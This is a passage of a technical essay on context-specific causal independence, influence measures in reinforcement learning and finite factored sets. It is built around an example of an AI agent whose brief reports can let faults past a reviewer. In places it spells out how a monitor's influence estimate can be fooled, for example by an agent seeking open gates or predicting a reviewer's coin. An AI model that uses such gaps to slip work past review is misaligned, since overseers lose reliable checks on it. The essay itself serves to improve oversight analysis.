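| Labelled graph | rows connected by a series of vacuous edges | O ⊥ G given F, when the report is full, together with the independence above | 4 |
| Staged tree | any rows | with an open gate, O has the same probabilities for a brief report as for a missing one | 4 |

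Duarte and Solus note that a DAG is a CStree in which all contexts for a given variable fix the same parents. Tree-structured tables lie between DAGs and CStrees in generality, because each leaf corresponds to a context but the contexts must fit a sequence of tests.

Labelled graphs can represent every CStree. Within any group of rows that a context defines, we can get from one row to any other by changing one unfixed variable at a time. Each change leaves the probabilities the same, so a label can record it. However, a CStree can't represent the labelled graph for the review outcome. With the fault fixed, the group "sealed or full" has three rows, but a context for two two-valued variables can pick out only one, two or four, so a CStree can express either independence alone but not both together.

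The last step uses the version of the example in which the agent may submit no report. A label can show that the report makes no difference at all, but not that two of its three values have the same effect. A staged tree shows this by giving the nodes for those two values the same colour.

### Context-induced graphs

All of these forms describe the whole model. Answering a question about a particular context requires the graph for that context, which can be defined in more than one way. The context-specific graph of the previous section omits every edge that is vacuous in the context. Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, propose a stricter alternative, the context-induced graph. They remove edges one at a time, and remove an edge only if the variables whose values make it vacuous are still parents of the node it points to.

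In the context "gate = sealed, report = full", the sealed gate makes A → O vacuous and the full report makes G → O vacuous. The context-specific graph therefore omits both edges, leaving F as O's only parent (apart from any exogenous variable). Under the stricter rule, we can remove A → O first, but the report is then no longer a parent of O, so it can't justify removing G → O. If we remove G → O first, A → O has to stay. The same context therefore has two equally correct context-induced graphs.

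The restriction keeps the probability tables accurate. If O has only F as a parent, its table can hold only one probability of a halt given a fault. That probability is 0.9 in this context, but 0.3 when the gate is open and the report is brief. If G → O stays, the entry for a fault and a sealed gate is 0.9, which is correct for any report. Chen and Darwiche require that whenever the remaining parents' values agree with the context, the probabilities are the same for every value of the removed parents. Context-specific graphs give correct independences but don't have this property.

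A modeller who only wants to test independence can use the context-specific graph, which is unique and easier to construct. The context-induced graph is useful for breaking a causal effect into parts and computing each part from the reduced tables. But the number of context-induced graphs can grow exponentially, so Chen and Darwiche use a heuristic to choose one.

Even a context-induced graph can mislead if it is read as an ordinary causal graph. In another of Chen and Darwiche's examples, X affects Z, Z affects Y, and a hidden variable U affects all three, except that U has no influence on Z when X = x. The reduced graph for that context omits U → Z, so a standard formula would seem to give the effect of setting X to x from observational data alone. But Chen and Darwiche construct two models that produce the same data and have different effects, so the data can't determine the effect. The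 formula fails because it also relies on cases where X has other values, and U still influences Z in those cases.

### Choosing a form

For a model with a few switches, such as the gate, a labelled graph is the best default. It fits in one diagram, represents both independences in the review example, and gives the context-specific graph directly. A tree may be better for collecting the probabilities from a person, since its branches read like rules. Boutilier and colleagues count this among its main advantages. If the audience wants to see what happens when the gate is sealed, a CStree's separate graphs show it without labels.

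A staged tree is the natural choice when later variables exist only on some branches. Suppose the agent may appeal against a halt, and a second reviewer then upholds or overturns it. If the first reviewer lets the agent continue, there is no appeal and no second verdict. *Staged trees for discrete longitudinal data* (2024) uses non-symmetric event trees for processes like this, where the possible future events depend on past ones. The appeal adds 16 branching nodes to the review tree, compared with 48 if every branch had to include both new variables. CStrees and labelled graphs do require every variable to have a value on every run, so a modeller would have to invent one such as "no appeal". (Decision problems in which the agent's options depend on the branch raise further questions, which belong with influence diagrams.)

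A staged tree can always give the same number to all the rows that satisfy a condition of the form "A or B". *Learning and interpreting asymmetry-labeled DAGs* (2023) gives an example from a study of fear of COVID-19, where one stage covers the values "low" and "medium" of a variable but not its third value. A labelled graph can do this only when vacuous edges connect the rows, as with "sealed or full". Boutilier and colleagues also mention grouping rows by arbitrary logical conditions. This is fully general, but they say it makes both calculation and the detection of context-specific independences harder.

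Two variables can be independent given A and independent given B, but dependent given only that "A or B" is true. In the guard example, gender and badge are independent among spies and also among visitors. Suppose spies and visitors are equally common, and 90% of spies and half of visitors are men. Then, among spies and visitors together, about 64% of men wear a badge but only 17% of women do, because men are more likely to be spies and only the spies in this group wear badges. The label "spy, visitor" therefore lists two separate contexts, and a modeller can't replace it with the single condition "not a worker".

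A threshold on a continuous variable is also an event, not a context. Suppose the reviewer uses the independent logs whenever a suspicion score is 10 or higher. If the score matters only through whether it reaches 10, the modeller can replace it with a two-valued variable, "at least 10" or "below 10", and any of the forms will work. Chen and Darwiche give an example with this kind of context, in which a company ignores an employee's degree when setting their job level if they have at least ten years of experience.

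Replacing the score with a two-valued variable loses information if the score also matters below the threshold, for instance if a reviewer is warier at 9 than at 2. Keeping both variables creates impossible combinations, such as a score of 12 with "below 10", and the intersection rule from the previous section assumes that every combination has positive probability. A tree avoids this duplication because one node can test whether the score is at least 10, and nodes further down the "below 10" branch can test it more finely. The path test still works, but it then shows that the report is irrelevant given each exact score of 10 or more, which is a different claim from independence given only that the score is at least 10. Staged trees need a finite list of branches at each node. Cremaschi and colleagues let continuous variables influence which nodes share a colour, but they keep those variables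 outside the tree, so a threshold on one of them cannot appear as a branch.

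## When independence in a context means that an action has no effect there

An overseer who sees that reviewers halt equally often after full and brief reports when the gate is sealed might conclude that the agent can't influence those reviews. In the review example, this is correct. But the overseer has gone from how often things happen to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the step is not always safe. Three claims about the context "gate = sealed" need to be kept apart:

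- Statistical independence: the report carries no information about the outcome, so P(O | A, G = sealed) = P(O | G = sealed).
- An unresponsive mechanism: as long as the gate is sealed, the structural function for O gives the same result for every report, whatever the fault status and the reviewer's leniency e.
- No effect of intervening: if we take any run with a sealed gate, change the report and let everything downstream respond, the outcome stays the same.

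In the original example, if the mechanism is unresponsive, intervening has no effect. The report can't change the fault, the gate or the reviewer's leniency, and it can affect the outcome only through the arrow A → O. If the report also went to a supervisor who could overrule the reviewer, the lack of effect would no longer follow.

If intervening on the report has no effect on the reviewer's decision, the two are also statistically independent, because the agent writes without seeing the fault or the gate, and so runs with full reports and runs with brief ones have the same mix of faults and reviewers. If the agent could instead see the fault and wrote a brief report exactly when there was one, reviewers behind a sealed gate would halt after 90% of brief reports and 10% of full ones, even though the reports had no effect on their decisions.

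A vacuous edge guarantees an unresponsive mechanism only if we also assume something about the structural function, such as the rule that the reviewer halts when e is below the table entry. Without such an assumption, the action's effects on individual decisions can cancel out. As we have seen, a brief report can make a reviewer miss faults and raise false alarms in proportions that leave the overall rate of halts unchanged. Effects can also cancel over chance, as when a reviewer tosses a coin and halts on heads after a full report and on tails after a brief one. The reviewer halts half the time in either case, so the rows of the table are identical and A → O counts as vacuous. Yet the other report would have reversed every decision. An agent can exploit this only if it can predict the coin, in which case it controls the outcome completely.

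The mechanism may still respond to the report even when intervening has no effect, because the report could influence the outcome by two routes whose effects always cancel.

### When the report affects the gate

So far, the gate has been fixed before the agent writes. Suppose now that a brief report triggers an automatic scan of the work, which usually seals the gate if there is a fault. After a full report, the gate is sealed with probability 0.5. After a brief one, it is sealed with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.4 if there isn't. The table for O is unchanged, and the graph gains two arrows, A → G and F → G.

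Sealing is equally common after either report, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. An auditor who checks only how often the gate is sealed will find no sign that the report affects it. But the sealed runs are no longer the same kind of run:

| Gate | Report | Share of runs with a fault | P(halt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sealed | full | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| sealed | brief | 0.36 | 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.388 |
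| open | full | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| open | brief | 0.04 | 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.06 |

When the gate is sealed, reviewers halt more often after a brief report, although they never read it. This is a selection effect. The brief report changes which runs end up with a sealed gate, and more of those runs contain a fault. In the graph, G is a collider on the path A → G ← F → O, and looking only at sealed runs means observing G. CSI-separation correctly doesn't imply that A and O are independent here, because deleting the vacuous edge A → O leaves the path through the fault open. Observing the fault as well blocks that path, so O ⊥ A | F, G = sealed.

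The total effect of the report is the difference between a halt probability of 0.26 for a full report and 0.5 × 0.388 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.224 for a brief one. A brief report therefore makes a halt less likely overall, even though halts are more common after brief reports in the sealed runs. The open runs are also misleading. In those runs, the chance of a halt is 0.20 lower after a brief report, but if engineers held the gate open, the reduction would be 0.16, as in the original example. If they held it sealed, there would be no reduction.

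Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose that, after a brief report, the gate is open on 84% of runs with a fault and 4% of runs without one. Then 84% of the open runs with a brief report contain a fault, and reviewers halt on 0.84 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 26% of them, the same as after a full report. The outcome is statistically independent of the report when the gate is open, even though a brief report cuts the chance of catching a fault from 0.9 to 0.3.

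Intervening can have an effect even when the mechanism is unresponsive, because a different report might have left the gate open. Suppose the gate is sealed whenever a number g, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below the relevant probability in the table. Among the sealed runs with a full report, a brief report would have left the gate sealed on all those with a fault. On those without a fault, it would have opened the gate on the fifth with g between 0.4 and 0.5, lowering the chance of a halt there from 0.1 to 0.05. The brief report would have prevented a halt on 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.8% of the sealed runs with a full report. If the gate drew a separate number for each kind of report, the figure would be 3.6%. No experiment can show which figure is right, because each run has only one report.

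So "the report has no effect when the gate is sealed" is true here only if it means "as long as the gate stays sealed". (Whether the agent would want to open the gate is a question about its incentives.)

Contexts that depend on the variables under study are common elsewhere. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) discusses soil moisture, which determines whether certain feedbacks between soil and heat operate but itself depends on rainfall and heat flux. Analysing only the samples from dry soil would introduce a spurious correlation between rainfall and heat flux. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) adds that selecting samples by context can also make links seem to vanish, and that such a context can be a mediator, passing on part of the effect, as the gate does here.

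### Defining irrelevance by the mechanism

Since statistical independence is an unreliable guide, we could define irrelevance through the structural function instead. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, which is about when analysts can safely fill in missing data from the data they have. They call an edge A → B c-inactive in a context if the function for B doesn't vary with A when B's other parents are held fixed, over the parent values possible in that context. This must hold for every value of B's exogenous variable, which rules out the coin-tossing reviewer. The context must have positive probability, and B must not be an ancestor of the variables that define the context.

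Under the definition, A can affect the context, so A → O is c-inactive when the gate is sealed, even in the version with the scan. Mathur and colleagues point out that B may still depend statistically on A in such a context, for example if A is associated with another parent of B (here, the fault).

They describe three ways in which a context can make an edge inactive:

- The context variable is itself a parent of B. In their example, access to palliative care may affect whether a terminally ill patient opts for assisted suicide, but not in a US state where assisted suicide is illegal.
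- The context forces the value of some other parent. If the night shift always seals the gate, A → O is inactive in the context "shift = night", although the shift is not a parent of O.
- The context restricts A to values that make no difference, perhaps to a single value. If a rule makes the agent write full reports on weekdays, A → O is inactive on weekdays.

The definitions in the earlier sections cover only contexts that fix other parents of B. Allowing contexts that fix non-parents is useful when records include the shift but not whether the gate was open. But the context must force the gate closed on every run. If the night shift left it open on one run in a thousand, the edge would be active at night.

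To test for independence, Mathur and colleagues prune the graph and check for d-separation, as in CSI-separation, but they delete edges by a different rule. For each node that isn't an ancestor of the context variables, they take a largest possible set of parents, excluding context variables, that is c-inactive as a group, and delete the arrows from those parents to the node. This test is also sound, meaning that d-separation in the pruned graph implies independence in the context. The converse requires an assumption they call c-faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. The example with 84% and 4% violates it, since A → O is active when the gate is open but A and O are independent in that context.

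Testing the parents as a group matters because someone who tests the edges one at a time might remove too many. Suppose the past records, in which the agent wrote a brief report exactly when it saw an open gate, come from an old version of the agent. In the context "version = old", the report never varies while the gate stays fixed, so A → O is c-inactive. The gate also never varies while the report stays fixed, so G → O is c-inactive too. But the two edges are not c-inactive together, because the outcome differs between a sealed gate with a full report and an open gate with a brief one. The pruned graph can therefore omit either edge but not both.

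### An action that never varied

This example and the weekday rule show that intervening can have an effect even when there is c-inactivity. The old agent's report had a large effect whenever the gate was open, but we never saw an open gate with a full report.

A missing edge can therefore mean that the mechanism has changed or that the values have stayed within a narrow range. In *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases with an example. Suppose a quantity Y depends on temperature, but only above freezing. If winter temperatures never rise above freezing, Y is independent of temperature in winter, although the mechanism is the same all year. The paper defines two graphs for each context. The descriptive graph includes an edge only if the cause affects the outcome over the values that occur in that context. The physical graph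 includes it if the cause affects the outcome over the values that occur anywhere in the data, under that context's mechanisms. In winter, the edge from temperature to Y is missing from the descriptive graph but present in the physical one.

The descriptive graph is enough to predict what the old agent's reviewers did, but an evaluator needs the physical graph to predict what would have happened after a different report. The causal diagram sometimes shows which kind of change has occurred, because Rabel and colleagues prove that a mechanism can change with the context only if the context variable is one of its parents. The agent's version is not a parent of O, so the edge A → O can't have disappeared as a result of reviewers treating the old agent differently.

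The physical graph still covers only values that occur somewhere in the data. If no version of the agent ever wrote a report addressed to the gate's operator, no amount of past data can show what effect such a report would have unless we also assume something about how the mechanism extrapolates.

### Scoring the agent's influence in each state

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have turned these ideas into measurements. A robot arm can move an object only when the object is within reach, so it helps to know in which states the arm's actions matter. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) start from a graph with edges from the current state S and the action A to every component of the next state. For a particular state s, they form a local causal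 graph by removing edges until each remaining edge carries some dependence given the other parents. The agent is in control of component S′ⱼ in state s if the edge A → S′ⱼ remains under every policy with full support, meaning one that gives every action some chance in every state.

When a policy sets the action, the edge is present exactly when S′ⱼ and A are dependent given S = s (their Proposition 1). Statistical and causal irrelevance coincide here because the state is complete and comes before the action. Nothing hidden can influence both the action and the result, and the action can't affect which runs count as being in state s.

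By Proposition 2, if S′ⱼ and the action are independent under one policy with full support, they are independent under every policy. The result requires full support. The old agent never varied its report within a state, so its report and the outcome were independent in every state, including those where the report mattered most.

Seitzer and colleagues score influence by conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the result in a given state:

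C(s) = average over actions a of D( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The formula therefore compares the result of each action with the average result over all actions. It is computed for a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.

In the original review example, the state consists of whether there is a fault and whether the gate is open or sealed. If the agent picks each report half the time, the score is 0 when the gate is sealed, about 0.30 bits when it is open and there is a fault, and about 0.007 bits when it is open and there is no fault. This ranking is sensible, but if the agent writes a brief report only 1% of the time, the score for an open gate and a fault drops to about 0.015 bits. Proposition 2 guarantees only that this score stays above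 zero. An evaluator who measured influence under the agent's own policy and applied a threshold could therefore miss an agent that has a large influence but rarely uses it, which is a good reason to use equal probabilities.

The score also depends on the state being complete. In the version with the scan, scoring the sealed runs while ignoring the fault would give about 0.014 bits, all of it from selection. That is twice the score for an open gate without a fault.

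In practice, a neural network has to learn how actions lead to next states, and the score is an estimate from 64 sampled actions. Seitzer and colleagues tested it on a simple task of hitting an object so that it slides to a target, and on a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every state with influence gets a higher score than every state without it:

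| Method | Sliding task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| conditional mutual information | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| contact reported by the simulator | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| unpredictability of the next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| attention weights of a transformer | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The simulator supplied the right answers for the sliding task. For the robot arm, they came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step, so the 0.96 measures agreement with that rule.

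The score also helped agents learn. The robot arm reached a 60% success rate four times as fast with a bonus for reaching states where it had influence. It learned to grasp, lift and hold the object within 2,000 episodes when given only the bonus and no task. In a review, the same bonus would train an agent to look for open gates.

The score covers one step at a time, so an agent that could open the gate now and write its report later would score zero for influence on the outcome while the gate was still sealed. The method also requires an accurate model of the dynamics and a fully observed state, already divided into meaningful components.

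### Regions of states and the causes of one outcome

A score for each state doesn't measure how far the agent could depart from its actual behaviour before the answer changed. Pitis, Creager and Garg, in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, work with regions of states and actions instead. Their local causal model restricts every structural function to a region and drops the arrows that make no difference within it. For example, when a robot's two arms are far apart, the model splits into two halves that don't interact.

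An intervention is "within the bounds" of a local model if the values before and after the change both lie in the model's region. An evaluator can check this directly. For example, in the region "report = full", the local graph has no arrow from the report to the outcome, but this doesn't show that switching to a brief report would have no effect, because the switch leaves the region.

Pitis and colleagues generate training data by taking two recorded transitions and swapping parts that don't interact with the rest. They keep the result only if those parts are still separate after the swap. They also prove that two regions can be merged only if the structural functions agree in both. For example, suppose Y copies X when a switch is off and reverses it when the switch is on. The switch has no effect on Y within either region, but it does when the two are combined.

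Hwang, Kwak and colleagues prove in *Quantized Local Independence Discovery for Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that shrinking a region can remove edges from its graph but never add any. A region with one state and one action has no edges, so a sparse graph is informative only if its region is reasonably large. Hwang and colleagues therefore look for a few high-probability regions with sparse graphs. These regions are events and need not be contexts.

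Neither the score nor the local graph shows whether a particular action caused what happened. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an arm close to an object counts as being in control even if it is moving away, because another action would have touched the object. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) use a block on a line to show a related difficulty with the usual definitions of an actual cause. A pusher at position 49 moves a block from 50 to 52 while an obstacle sits behind them at 20. Under those definitions, the obstacle's position counts as a cause of the block's movement, however far away it is, because the obstacle could have been in front of the block and stopped it.

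They divide the states into regions, called invariant preimages, and within each region the outcome depends only on certain variables. A variable can be a functional actual cause only if the outcome depends on it in the region that contains the actual state. They prefer the division that needs the fewest variables, summed over all states. In a small version of the example with twelve states, the obstacle is a cause only in the two states where it is directly in the way.

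In the review example, once we fix the reviewer's leniency, only the fault affects whether the halt occurs throughout the event "sealed or full". If the division uses that event as a region, a full report written with an open gate is not a cause of the halt. The mutual information score for the same run is still positive, because the agent could have written a brief report. An investigator explaining a past halt might prefer the causal judgment, but an overseer who wants to know where the agent could do harm needs the score.

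Chuck and colleagues learn the causes with two neural networks. One selects variables for each state, and the other predicts the outcome from only those variables. On a simulated pushing task, the method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for a method based on the model's gradients, 39% for one based on attention and 41% for one that substitutes random values. On a small version of the game Breakout, the error rates were 3.6%, 10%, 16% and 35%, in the same order. Without tuning, the method can end up labeling nothing as a cause, or everything.

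### Prediction, removal and randomisation

Choosing the fewest variables needed for prediction can discard a real cause. In the old agent's records, the agent wrote a brief report exactly when the gate was open. The fault and either one of the other two variables therefore predict the outcome as well as all three together, so a model fitted to use few inputs can leave out either the report or the gate.

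Several recent models learn local graphs by a similar preference. *SPARTAN* (Lei and Schölkopf, 2024) trains a transformer to predict how objects in a scene will move while penalising connections between them. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the permitted connections depend on the current state, so they can be read as a local causal graph. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides several objects during training and learns which other variables are needed to recover each one, but it describes the result as sufficient for prediction and does not claim to recover true causal interactions. *WhatIf* (2026) observes that earlier models learn local edges for predicting what actually happens. Such a graph can suggest where to look for influence, but a missing edge is weak evidence that an action doesn't matter.

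A different approach is to ask what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) say that one object interacts with another if removing the first would change the probability of the observed transition. They train a model on episodes in which different objects are missing, then use it to simulate removals. Keeping mainly the episodes in which the agent's actions affected the target object reduced the data agents needed to learn by up to a factor of four.

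The result of this test depends on what counts as the absence of an action. Suppose again that a reviewer with an open gate treats a missing report like a brief one. A brief report then has the same effect as no report, so the test finds no interaction for it, but it does find one for a full report. This is backwards for oversight, because the brief report is the one that lets faults through.

Comparing actions with each other avoids the problem. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) scores an action by how far its result differs from the policy's average result. Under a single policy, however, an action can score zero by coincidence. If three kinds of report led to halts with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent used them equally often, the second would match the average of 0.6 and score zero. The paper's proof that a zero score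 means no effect requires the score to be zero under every policy.

All of these methods can go wrong if something hidden influences both the action and what the agent observes. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show that a variable the agent can't affect may then share more information with its actions than one it does affect. To correct for this, they record one set of episodes under an ordinary policy and another with random actions, and test whether each observed variable differs between the two.

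They then trained agents using only the variables that passed the test. In 11 of 12 simulated control settings, these agents did as well as agents given the true list of controllable variables. In the hardest version of a reaching task, the average score was 907 with the variables that passed the test, 925 with the true list, 9 with variables chosen by conditional mutual information from ordinary records, and 8 with all variables. But in one walking task, agents scored 902 with all variables and 792 with only those that passed the test.

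The test shows whether an agent can affect a variable, but not in which states. To find that out, an evaluator would have to randomise the report separately in each context, with the context settled before the agent wrote. Randomising alone isn't enough, because in the version with the scan, an agent that chose its report by tossing a coin would still produce halt rates of 0.26 and 0.388 behind the sealed gate.

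## Contexts as events in finite factored sets

So far, every context has fixed the values of variables already in the model. In the review example, however, the report decides the outcome on exactly those runs where the gate is open and that day's reviewer would halt after a full report but continue after a brief one. This set of runs is an event, but no variable in the model represents it, and no assignment of values to F, G, A, O and U specifies it.

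We could add a variable for it, but the new variable would be a function of the gate, the fault and the reviewer's leniency, and d-separation works badly with such variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant starts from a set of possible worlds instead of a list of variables. He objects that the conclusions of Pearl's methods depend partly on how someone has divided the world into variables, perhaps poorly. With a finite factored set, we can answer questions about any variable or event definable on those worlds.

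### Worlds, factors and histories

Two coin tosses give four possible worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT. A partition divides the worlds into non-overlapping parts, like a question with one part for each answer. For example, "How did the first coin land?" divides them into {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. In this framework, a variable is a partition.

A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one world. For example, "first coin" and "second coin" form a factorization of the four worlds of two coin flips. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with a factorization of it.

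In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes the factors as independent sources of randomness. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a similar description in the online discussion of Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), where he says that everything we observe is a deterministic function of independent noise variables. This resembles a model with structural functions and exogenous variables, except that there is no graph and the functions can be anything.

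The history of a partition X, h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the answer to X. The history of "first coin" is {first coin}. The history of "do the coins match?" is {first coin, second coin}, because neither coin alone determines the answer. X is before Y if h(Y) includes all of h(X), so the first coin is before the match. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

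Orthogonality is stricter than statistical independence. If both coins are fair, the result of the first says nothing about whether they match, since the chance of a match is one half either way. But the first coin and the match are not orthogonal, because both depend on the first coin. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match becomes slightly more likely when the first coin shows heads, and the independence disappears. The two coins themselves stay independent whatever their biases. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, use the same example to motivate the term "structural independence", their name for orthogonality. (They bias the first coin, which on its own would leave the independence intact.)

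### How an event can entangle factors

When we learn that an event E has occurred, histories can change. The history of X given E, written h(X | E), is the smallest set H of factors that meets two requirements:

1. Among the worlds in E, the values of the factors in H settle X.
2. E does not tie the factors in H to the others. If we take any two worlds in E and build a third, with its H factors from one and its remaining factors from the other, the third world is also in E.

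X and Y are orthogonal given E if h(X | E) and h(Y | E) have no factor in common.

Let E be the event that the coins match, {HH, TT}. The set {first coin} determines how the first coin landed, so it meets requirement 1. But taking the first coin from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which is not in E, so the set fails requirement 2. The history of the first coin given E is therefore both coins, and so is the history of the second. The coins are orthogonal before we condition on E but not afterwards, which is right, because someone who knows that the coins match can infer one from the other.

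The four worlds form a square, with a row for each result of the first coin, a column for each result of the second, and HH and TT on a diagonal. An event such as "the first coin shows heads" fills a row, and conditioning on it leaves the coins independent. The event in Pearl's example, that at least one coin shows tails, covers three of the four cells, and conditioning on it makes the coins dependent.

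In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant gives an equivalent method, which is to merge factors until the event is rectangular and then check whether the histories overlap. If the event is that two coins match, we have to merge those coins into one factor with four values. A third coin stays separate, so it is still orthogonal to both.

A context that fixes some factors at particular values is always a rectangular event, but one that fixes a variable computed from several factors, such as "outcome = halt", often is not.

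### What it means to observe an event

Garrabrant uses these definitions to say when an agent's choice can matter only if some event holds. Let the partition A represent the agent's options, and let W be a partition that records everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant says that A observes E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E fails.

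The first condition means that the choice can't affect whether E holds, and the second means that it can't affect anything in W when E fails. The choice can therefore matter only when E holds, so the agent can safely choose as if E were true. The word "observes" is a little misleading, because the definition doesn't require E to be true or the agent to receive any signal.

In the discussion of the talk, Garrabrant works through an example in which an agent raises its left or right hand after a coin toss. In the version without observation, there are four worlds and two factors, the coin and the hand, and W distinguishes all four worlds. The coin and the hand are orthogonal, so the first condition holds for the event "heads". But given tails, the coin is fixed and only the hand can vary, so the choice and W both have history {hand}, and the second condition fails. The agent can't safely choose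 a hand as if the coin had landed heads, because it raises the same hand if the coin landed tails.

In the version with observation, the agent chooses a policy with one instruction for heads and one for tails. There are now three factors (the coin, the heads instruction and the tails instruction) and eight worlds. W records the coin and the hand that actually goes up, but not what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The histories are these:

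| Partition | History | History given heads | History given tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | {coin} | empty | empty |
| heads instruction | {heads instruction} | {heads instruction} | {heads instruction} |
| tails instruction | {tails instruction} | {tails instruction} | {tails instruction} |
| W | all three factors | {heads instruction} | {tails instruction} |

The heads instruction is orthogonal to the coin, and given tails it is orthogonal to W, so it observes heads. By the same argument, the tails instruction observes tails. The policy as a whole doesn't observe heads, because it includes the tails instruction, which matters when the coin lands tails.

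Garrabrant has a second definition for observing a whole variable rather than one event. The choice must be orthogonal to the variable and must split into parts, one for each value, such that each part is orthogonal to W whenever its value does not hold. The policy splits this way, so it observes the coin. The single choice of a hand does not split this way because it has only two options. If two parts together make up the choice, at least one must be the whole choice, which matters after both heads and tails.

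### Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

Two thought experiments from decision theory show how each condition can fail. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one box or two. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, the large box is empty. In Gary Drescher's transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the large box exactly when the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large box full.

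The agent sees a full box, but this does not count as observing that the box is full. The history of "the box is full" is {choice if full}, which is also the history of the choice, so the two are not orthogonal and the first condition fails, as Garrabrant notes. An agent that takes "the box is full" as given and grabs both boxes would have found the large box empty. The second condition holds. If the box is empty, the choice for a full box must have been "take both", so the history of that choice given an empty box is the empty set.

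In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails and must decide whether to pay. This time the first condition holds, because the decision has no effect on the coin. The second fails, because the agent's winnings after heads depend on what it would have done after tails. An agent that considers only the tails worlds will refuse, since paying loses $100 there, but a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average.

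An overseer can create the same structure. Suppose the reviewer behind a sealed gate ran a copy of the agent to see what it would have written with the gate open, and halted the agent if that would have been misleading. The instruction for an open gate would then matter on sealed runs too.

### The review example as a factored set

To apply the definition to the review example, we need its factors. The fault, the gate and the report provide three. The fourth is the reviewer's leniency, the number e from the opening section. Since the set of worlds must be finite, we divide e into five levels at the points where some decision changes:

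| Leniency | Share of reviewers | When the reviewer halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | always |
| 2 | 5% | always, except after a brief report with an open gate and no fault |
| 3 | 20% | whenever there is a fault |
| 4 | 60% | when there is a fault, except after a brief report with an open gate |
| 5 | 10% | never |

These shares reproduce the table for O, and the four factors give 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 worlds.

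Let E be "gate = open" and let W be the review outcome. The report's history is {report} and the gate's is {gate}, so the first condition holds. Given a sealed gate, the report's history is still {report} and the history of W is {fault, leniency}. These histories share no factor, so the second condition also holds and the report observes E. The agent never sees the gate, but it can write every report as if the gate were open, because what it writes makes no difference when the gate is sealed.

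The result depends on what W includes. If the agent also cared about the effort of writing a full report, W would include that effort. The report would then matter even when the gate is sealed, and the second condition would fail.

It also depends on the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any Bayesian network into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for each combination of its parents' values. O then has eight factors, one per row of the table. When the gate is sealed, the reviewer's responses to a full and a brief report come from separate factors. The report therefore determines which factor applies, and the second condition fails even if the two rows have equal probabilities. This is correct for the coin-tossing reviewer of the previous section, whose individual decisions depended on the report although the halt rates did not. To state that the reviewer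 does not read the report, the modeller has to use the same factor for both rows.

Now suppose the report can affect the gate. We replace the gate factor with two, one for the gate's position after a full report and one for its position after a brief report. The history of the gate's position now includes the report, so the first condition fails, and the agent can no longer treat the gate's position as a fact about the world unaffected by its choice. The second condition still holds because, given a sealed gate, the history of the report consists of the report and the two gate factors, while the history of the outcome is still {fault, leniency}.

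If sealing also depends on the fault, as in the automatic scan version, both conditions fail. Conditioning on a sealed gate then makes the report and the fault dependent, which is the selection effect from the previous section.

No variable represents the event that the report decides the outcome. Call this event D. It occurs when the gate is open and either there is a fault and the leniency is 4, or there is no fault and the leniency is 2. In the original example, its probability is 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.032. The complement of D is not rectangular, and it entangles the gate, the fault and the leniency, but it does not constrain the report. The report therefore observes D. D is also the smallest event that the report observes, because any event that omits part of D omits worlds where changing the report changes the outcome.

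"Gate = open" covers 20% of runs and D covers only 3.2%, so D describes the agent's influence much more precisely. But an overseer can check whether the gate is open, whereas no one can directly see what a reviewer would have done with a different report.

Both conditions are all-or-nothing. If reviewers look at the report on even one sealed run in a thousand, the report no longer observes the open gate. Garrabrant suggests that an agent might adopt orthogonality as a simplifying assumption that is only approximately true. For a safety assessment, someone would then have to measure the error, because the definition doesn't quantify it.

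### What the theorem adds to d-separation

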